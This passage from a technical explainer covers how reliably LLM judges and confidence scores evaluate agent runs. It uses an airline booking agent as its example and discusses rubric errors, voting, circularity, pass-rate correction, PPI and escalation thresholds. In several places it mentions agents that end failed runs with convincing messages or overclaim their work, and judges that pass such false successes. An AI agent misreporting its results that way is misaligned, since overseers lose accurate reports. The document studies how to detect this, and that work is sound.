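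The judges' two main errors were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one run, the agent had to keep its hidden instructions secret. It refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the hidden rule against revealing it, and the judge passed the run because the key was safe. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that correctly described a safeguard because the report didn't explicitly call the safeguard necessary.

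Using stricter instructions to counter leniency did not work for every judge. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding runs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The airline would have to test such a prompt on its own labelled runs.

Small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right on 90% of checks and its errors are independent, it gets all ten checks right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If the airline accepts only runs that pass all ten, the judge would reject 65% of flawless runs but accept only about 4% of runs with exactly one violation (0.1 × 0.9⁹). Most of its errors would therefore waste reviewers' time rather than let bad bookings through. With a lenient judge, most errors would be bad bookings let through.

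### Several criteria in one call

Peng and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes when a judge checks several criteria in one call to save tokens. They used six judges and a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, accuracy rose or fell slightly. On coding runs, every judge was less accurate with four or five criteria per call. With five, Kimi K2.6's accuracy fell by 20 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.

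One cause is interference, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on the others in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* tested this by adding, removing and reordering criteria, and by inserting unrelated ones. On the medical checklists of HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together. But because each checklist has many criteria, all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain these differences, because repeating the same prompt gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

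For the airline, a run could pass the criterion on the passenger's consent when the judge checks it alone, but fail it when the prompt also asks about invented information. Either verdict could be wrong, but if a score depends on the length of the list of criteria, it can't be compared with scores from a different list.

The paper's remedy trains the judge to match its own separate verdicts:

1. The judge assesses all the criteria in one reply.
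2. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each part of that reply with only the matching criterion in its prompt.
3. Training moves the judge's token probabilities for each part towards those of the copy.

The training raised the share of answers with fully matching verdicts from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on scientific questions, but the share stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The training also requires access to the judge's weights, and it can't correct errors the judge makes when checking a single criterion in isolation.

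### Repeated votes

Another remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability p, three votes give the right majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge marks a criterion correctly with probability p = 0.8, taking the majority of three independent judgments raises accuracy to 90%. If the judge is usually wrong, with p = 0.3, the same vote lowers accuracy to 22%. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes consistent errors more likely. Confidence scores based on agreement among repeated answers have a similar problem, since a model that repeats the same mistake gets a high score.

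In Peng and colleagues' tests, five votes improved scores by up to 4.3 points on coding runs and at most 1.1 on research reports. More votes added little, and nine votes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on coding runs by 3.6 points. That judge was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. A single call was right on only 10.5% of those, and the majority of nine votes was wrong on all of them.

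### Wording that predicts the verdict

A judge's verdict should depend on what the agent did, so the criterion alone should not be enough to predict it reliably. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict verdicts on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics from the criteria, without the answers. The classifiers predicted the verdicts of a Qwen2.5 7B judge better than chance, and some of their scores on standard measures were above 0.8.

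This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. A perfect judge's verdicts would show the same pattern, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Answers will fail a criterion about a rare side effect more often than one about clear writing.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and had another model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama.

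Some of these failures may come from the test material, which a small Mistral model wrote and the researchers reviewed only in part or through a general quality check. The judge was also far weaker than the leading judges in RuVerBench, but the test is easy to repeat with a stronger one. For example, an airline could take a run in which the passenger agreed to a change, delete the agreement, and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

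### The circularity objection

If the airline agent misreads the rule on basic economy tickets, a judge based on the same model, with the same policy in its prompt, may misread it in the same way and pass the run. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on a University of New Hampshire website, calls this circularity. It argues that a judge with a prompt very similar to the agent's shares the agent's blind spots, so the scores look high and don't reveal the problem. According to the essay, better rubrics or prompts can't solve this with current models.

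The essay proposes that human experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and that the model only check whether each one is there. The protection disappears if a model also writes the list. RuVerBench gives this approach some support, since its criteria came from people and the best judges applied them about as accurately as human annotators. But Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria first, and an airline's list might not be as clear.

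Using a different model also helps. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs. A second judge could therefore expose many of the first one's errors. These figures are for pairs of judges, so they do not directly measure whether a judge shares the blind spots of the agent it assesses.

Evidence that comes from neither the judge nor the agent answers the objection more directly. In OverclaimBench, a Claude judge assessed Claude agents, but a program had already established which files the agents had read. A reference answer can also provide this evidence, as it did for GPT-4 on maths problems. The airline could give the judge the fare class and the correct interpretation of the basic economy rule, instead of leaving it to work out both.

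Human involvement doesn't guarantee independence either. The essay warns that experts may approve a model's suggestions without thinking, and proposes that people draft the criteria before a model extends them.

### Whether judges measure what they are meant to

A judge can give the same verdict each time (reliability) without measuring the intended quality (validity). Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992, but that it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

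Chehbouni and colleagues describe evidence that LLM judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. If an airline asks a judge to grade a reply's accuracy, the judge may give it too high a grade because it is polite and well written. Grading the reply again with only its tone changed would reveal this error, but repeating the same call would not.

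Agreement with people is the usual evidence of validity, but the figure depends on how researchers calculate it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, yet its Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.77. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

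A judge's ranking also depends on the benchmark. MT-Bench records which answer people prefer, while JudgeBench records which is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A company that chose it because it matches people's preferences could end up with a poor judge of whether a booking was correct.

Judges also tend to agree more on averages than on individual cases. The four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study ranked the summarising models similarly overall but agreed only modestly on single comparisons (κ between 0.29 and 0.52). *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which graded one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its average grades for five models broadly followed the direction of human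 ratings but not their size, and it often misgraded interpretations of excerpts where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. The human ratings covered only 60 interpretations, and newer judges may do better. Han and colleagues recommend using such grades to eliminate weak models, but not to replace human judgement of individual interpretations.

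## What decisions a judge or a confidence score can support

An airline can use a judge or a confidence score to estimate how often its agent succeeds, or to decide whether a particular booking should stand. Estimating the success rate requires much less accuracy on individual runs. A judge can be wrong about many runs and still give a good estimate, because the airline can use a sample of human labels to measure how far off the judge's average is. But a sample like this can't show whether the judge is wrong about a particular booking.

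### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 60% of a month's runs. People then label 140 other runs, chosen at random from the same month.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Failed runs | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The judge passes 90% of the good runs, which is its sensitivity q₁, and fails 80% of the bad ones, which is its specificity q₀. If θ is the agent's true success rate, the judge's pass rate should be

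p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In this example, the estimated success rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.70, or 57%. As a check, 1,000 runs at that rate contain 571 successes and 429 failures. The judge passes 514 of the successes and 86 of the failures, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% pass rate in the formula.

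Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The raw rate was only three points too high because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at this success rate, but the gap can be larger at other rates. If the agent succeeded 20% of the time, the judge would pass 34% of runs, and if it succeeded 95% of the time, the judge would pass 87%. A real improvement of ten points raises the judge's pass rate by only about seven, so an airline that compares raw pass rates from month to month will underestimate every change.

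Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same pairs of answers and used a random tenth of the votes to correct its verdicts. Over 100 random splits, the raw win rates of all six models were biased, while the corrected ones had almost no bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

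### Prediction-powered inference

The 140 labels already give an estimate without any judge, since 80 successes out of 140 is 57%. The judge is worth using only if it makes that figure more precise. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, starts with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labelled ones:

θ = pass rate on unlabelled runs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled runs

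People counted 80 successes and the judge counted 84, a difference of −4/140, or −2.9 points, so the estimate is 60 − 2.9 = 57.1%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a bad judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, the judge's verdicts have to be independent of the labelled runs, so if the airline tuned the judge's prompt on those 140 runs, it needs new labelled runs for the correction.

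A bad enough judge can make PPI less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ = success rate on labelled runs + λ · (pass rate on unlabelled runs − pass rate on labelled runs)

The judge has no influence when λ = 0, and the method is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The method chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so its variance is essentially never higher than at either of those values.

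*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. For the airline example, its formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Method | With 1,000 judged runs | With unlimited judged runs |
|---|---|---|
| 140 human labels alone | ±8.2 | ±8.2 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±9.3 | ±8.2 |
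| PPI | ±6.9 | ±6.2 |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 | ±5.8 |

The sensitivity correction does worse than the labels alone, and even with an unlimited number of judged runs it only matches them. It uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates but doesn't use the success rate among the labeled runs directly. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples, whatever the judge's error rates.

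Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged runs. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% it helps only if about half of the work is good. At 90% accuracy, it helps for success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models.

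### When the labels come from other runs

The sensitivity correction is more useful than PPI when the labelled runs are old. Suppose the airline improves its agent, and the success rate rises from 57% to 80%. The judge then passes 76% of runs. PPI still subtracts the 2.9 points estimated from the earlier labels and gives 73%. The sensitivity correction gives (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 80%, which is right. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI is reliable only if the judge's average error stays the same, and that this error changes with the success rate. Their correction requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

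But the judge's error rates can change too, especially when the airline switches to a different agent. Suppose a second agent ends its failed runs with more convincing messages, so the judge catches only 60% of those failures. This agent succeeds half the time, and the judge passes 65% of its runs. Correcting that pass rate with the judge's error rates on the first agent gives an estimated success rate of 64%. The airline would conclude that the second agent is seven points better than the first, when it is actually seven points worse.

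*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. It measured the judge's quality by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the other figures. On biology questions, a judge based on Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the two values were 0.64 and 0.67. For biology, correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy, although the true difference was positive.

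Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them, which offsets part of the saving from sharing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs, such as responses to simple and complicated requests.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how far any correction of this sort could go. They proved that the best possible unbiased method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

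1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the airline's judge, ρ² is exactly 0.5, so 140 labels can be worth at most 280. PPI++ reaches this limit when the number of judged runs is unlimited.

Their main theorem applies to a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many runs it assesses.

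This limit applies even when a judge usually agrees with people. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, and a judge passes 85 of the good runs and 5 of the bad ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, and its 90% pass rate equals the agent's true success rate. But ρ² is only 0.20, so the judge saves a fifth of the labels. The judge in the earlier example is right only 86% of the time but can save half. When nearly every run succeeds, a judge can agree with people most of the time while detecting few of the failures.

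Dorner and colleagues found that the multiplier stayed below two in experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, except when the strongest judges of 2024 assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities raised the multiplier somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. PPI accepts any number between 0 and 1 in place of a verdict, so it could also use an agent's confidence scores.

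Making the judge's task easier than the agent's removes the limit. Better judges don't remove it if the agents improve just as fast, because the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the agent's. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent can make the labels worth up to four times as many. The airline could make the judge's task easier by giving it the correct fare class and the rule that applies.

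Without any human labels, a judge may even rank agents in the wrong order. If a judge is right with probability r, the pass rate it reports can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Two agents are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 28 percentage points for a judge that is right 86% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. If the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a model that correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, loses a point for each additional correct answer.

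### When to send one booking to a person

For a single booking, the airline needs the chance that this run is wrong. Suppose a wrong booking costs $200, and a person can check one for $5. That is less than the $20 for a human agent who handles the whole request. If the reviewer catches every error, the airline should escalate when

(1 − c) · 200 > 5

which means whenever the confidence score c is below 0.975.

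A run scored 0.98 has an expected loss of 0.02 × $200 = $4, which is less than the $5 a review costs, so the airline lets it through. But if runs with that score are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is $40. Skipping the review then costs the airline a net $35 on average, or $35,000 over a thousand such runs. Errors of this size are realistic, since the agents in Lin and colleagues' tests overestimated their chance of success by at least 29 percentage points late in a run.

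The airline therefore has to check calibration near the threshold, which takes many labels. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2.5% of runs with this score fail, it would need to label 119 such runs and find no failures.

### The same verdict at two success rates

A judge's "pass" doesn't come with a probability, but the airline can work one out. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs and 25% of bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, about what Peng and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.7 on single criteria in coding runs. The share of failures among the runs it passes is

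(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) / [θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)]

The result depends heavily on the agent's success rate θ. The table shows what happens to 1,000 runs.

| Success rate | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Failures among passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 25 | 3% |
| 50% | 475 | 125 | 21% |

The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both rows, but an airline that tests it on simple rebookings and then uses it for complicated group trips could see the failure rate among passed bookings rise sevenfold.

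Even in the better row, a pass isn't quite reliable enough to justify skipping the review at the costs above. Before rounding, 2.8% of the passed runs are failures, so each passed run has an expected loss of $5.68, slightly more than a review costs. The agent would have to succeed in at least 91% of its runs before the airline could safely accept a pass from this judge without a review.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs of web agents, of which only 32% had succeeded according to experts. At a threshold of 0.5, a small model called Kev-4B passed 88% of the successful runs and about 22% of the failed ones, so 35% of the runs it passed were failures. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the runs it passed would be failures. The other judges were stricter. Between 11% and 23% of the runs they passed were failures,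 but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The paper recommends choosing the threshold for the intended use. For example, an airline would want a stricter threshold if a wrong booking cost it far more than a review.

### Why a rubric score of 0.7 is not a 70% chance

Some judges return a number between 0 and 1, but it may not be a probability. In the airline rubric, an agent that books the right flight (5 points) and asks about payment (2 points), but never gets the passenger's agreement (3 points), scores 0.7.

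This run would count as a success in *τ-bench*, which compares databases, but as a failure under the airline's policy, which requires consent. In this rubric, a score of 0.7 always means the same combination of criteria, so under either definition of success, either all runs with that score succeed or all of them fail. Raising the points for consent from 3 to 4 would lower the score to 7/11, or 0.64, without making failure any more likely.

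To turn rubric scores into probabilities, the airline has to label finished runs and measure how often runs with each score succeed. A confidence score needs the same recalibration. The airline could also fit a model to the separate verdicts instead of the total, so that a missing agreement is weighted by how much it affects the chance of success.

### P(True) is a judge that reports a probability

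P(True), one of the better confidence scores for agents, works much like a judge. In the tests by Bouchard and Chauhan, its prompt contained the same material a judge would get. It differs from a judge only in that it uses the probability of the word "True" instead of the word itself, and comes from the same model as the agent.

It therefore shares the weaknesses of both. It may repeat the agent's misreading of a fare rule because it is a judge from the agent's own family. It also needs calibration and access to token probabilities, since its output is a confidence score. Bouchard and Chauhan cut the transcript off at the agent's last action, which removed any later thanks or complaints from the passenger. An airline that runs the check before confirming a booking wouldn't have those messages either.

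A judge can also state its confidence. Advani had judges return a verdict and their confidence in it, then combined the two into a suspicion score for false success, which was used to rank runs. A verdict of "completed" with 0.9 confidence became a score of 0.1, and "not completed" with 0.9 confidence became 0.9.

Scores from different judges may not be comparable, so a rule such as "accept above 0.9" may mean something different for each judge. In a demonstration in CVS Health's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide to the company's software for confidence scores, GPT-4o answered 200 maths problems without showing any working and got about half right. GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models then rated the answers from 0 to 1. The software found that the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.99 for one judge, 0.5 for another and 0.03 for the third.

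None of the three was much use on this task. On the test half of the problems, their F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.68, and accepting every answer would have scored 0.68. The models are from 2024, and newer judges would probably do better, but their scores would still need checking against labels.

### Measuring a judge's own uncertainty

A judge's verdict is also the output of a language model, so the methods for scoring answers apply to it too. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a judge's confidence as the probability of the token that carries the verdict. Across six general-purpose judges, this probability averaged 0.65 when they graded single answers on MT-Bench and 0.80 when they compared two answers.

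Xie and colleagues suggest that judges are less certain without a second answer for comparison. The number of options probably matters too, because the judges graded on a scale from 0 to 9 but had only three choices in a comparison. A judge that splits its probability between 6 and 7 has low confidence in either grade, even though both grades mean that the answer is fairly good.

High certainty does not show that a judge is accurate. Llama 2 70B was the most certain judge, at 0.95, and also the most generous, with an average grade of 7.9 compared with 6.5 across all six judges. The answers came from a smaller Llama 2 model, so Xie and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 70B favoured its own family. But the test included no answers from other families, so Llama 2 70B may be just as generous and confident when grading those.

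Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether arguments can sway a judge:

1. For each possible verdict, the judge writes an argument that this verdict is correct.
2. The judge reads each argument in turn, and the software records the probability it then gives to every verdict.
3. The software averages these probabilities for each verdict. The uncertainty is low if exactly one average reaches a threshold and that verdict is the one the judge originally chose.

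Suppose the criterion is whether the passenger agreed to the change, and the threshold is 0.7. The table shows the probability of "yes" for two runs.

| Run | After an argument for "yes" | After an argument for "no" | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger wrote "Yes, please book it" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | low |
| The passenger wrote "That one sounds good" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | high |

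In the second run, the judge agrees with whichever argument it has just read, so a person should decide. The method takes 6 calls for a yes-or-no criterion and 30 for a five-point scale. It also needs token probabilities, despite the term "black-box" in the paper's title. In tests with three open models on five datasets, verdicts with low uncertainty were more often correct. However, a judge that consistently applies the wrong rule would give the same wrong verdict even after reading the argument against it, and the method would assign that verdict low uncertainty.

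Uncertainty of this kind is useful for choosing which runs to send to a person, but it can distort an estimate of the success rate. Suppose the judge abstains on 10% of good runs and 40% of bad ones because failures are harder to read. Of 1,000 runs with 571 successes, it gives a verdict on 514 good runs and 257 bad ones. Even if all of those verdicts are right, the estimated success rate is 67% instead of 57%. Dorner and colleagues warn about this problem with judges that abstain when their confidence is low. The airline can avoid it by including the human verdicts on the runs the judge skipped.

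### Combining a judge with a confidence score

The base-rate calculation used the agent's overall success rate. A calibrated confidence score can replace it with a separate rate for each run. If the judge passes the run, Bayes' rule gives

odds of success = c/(1 − c) · q₁/(1 − q₀)

For the judge that passes 95% of good runs and 25% of bad ones, the second factor is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 when the judge passes a run and 0.05/0.75 = 1/15 when it fails one.

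| Confidence score | Chance of success if the judge passes the run | If the judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 79% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 56% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 77% |

If the judge passes a run, the airline could let the booking stand at a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.975. The airline would also catch some runs that it would let through using the score alone, because a confidence of 0.98 would no longer be enough when the judge fails the run.

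The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the confidence score once the true outcome is known. This is often false. A misread fare rule can raise the agent's confidence and also mislead a judge based on the same model, in which case the calculation counts the same mistake twice. The assumption is more plausible if the judge comes from another developer or has evidence that the agent lacked.

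With labelled runs, the airline can skip the assumption and fit a model that predicts success from both signals. In 2025, Bouchard and Chauhan worked on such ensembles for single answers, combining LLM judges with token probabilities and agreement among samples. Their later method for whole runs is also a hybrid, because a judge decides whether the outcomes are equivalent and the confidence comes from how often they agree. Xie and colleagues combined the two during training by fine-tuning a judge called ConfiLM with confidence values as additional information. These values considerably improved its verdicts on 220 examples about the 2024 Olympics, which were unlike its training data.

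### Timing, cost, access, labels and errors

| | Confidence score | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some scores are ready before an action, others only after one or several full runs | Usually after the run, or before an action if the judge reads the draft |
| Cost | From almost nothing for token probabilities to several extra runs for agreement | At least one call, with the whole transcript as input |
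| Access | Token probabilities or activations for some scores, only text for others | Only text, but also the policy and evidence of what the tools did |
| Labels | Needed to calibrate the score and set a threshold | Not needed to start, but needed to measure and correct its errors |
| Typical errors | High confidence in a consistent mistake | Passing a convincing failure, or misreading a long transcript |

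The choice between a judge and a confidence score often depends on when the decision must be made. *EarlyEval* (2026) tries to make benchmarks cheaper to run by stopping an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. Two small models, each a set of decision trees, use features of the run so far to predict success and failure respectively, and the run stops when either model's confidence is high enough. *EarlyEval* rejects an LLM judge because calling one at every step would use up most of the computation that stopping early saves. The trees must be trained on finished runs with known outcomes, but one pair trained on a benchmark can then be used for new agents.

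An airline has fewer points to check because only a few actions change a booking, so it could call a judge once before each of these actions. If the trajectory is 50,000 tokens long, even one call would delay the passenger, but using a probability that the agent's model has already computed would not.

No result so far shows that acting on such scores during a run prevents harm. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs, and they caution that using an untested score as a safety gate could give false assurance and let confident but wrong changes through.

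A judge can point a reviewer to a specific fault, whereas a confidence score of 0.6 gives no reason, so the reviewer has to read the whole run. But if an agent booked the three o'clock flight and would have booked the six o'clock flight in four runs out of ten, a judge cannot detect that from one tidy transcript. Only repeated runs or the agent's own probabilities can reveal it.
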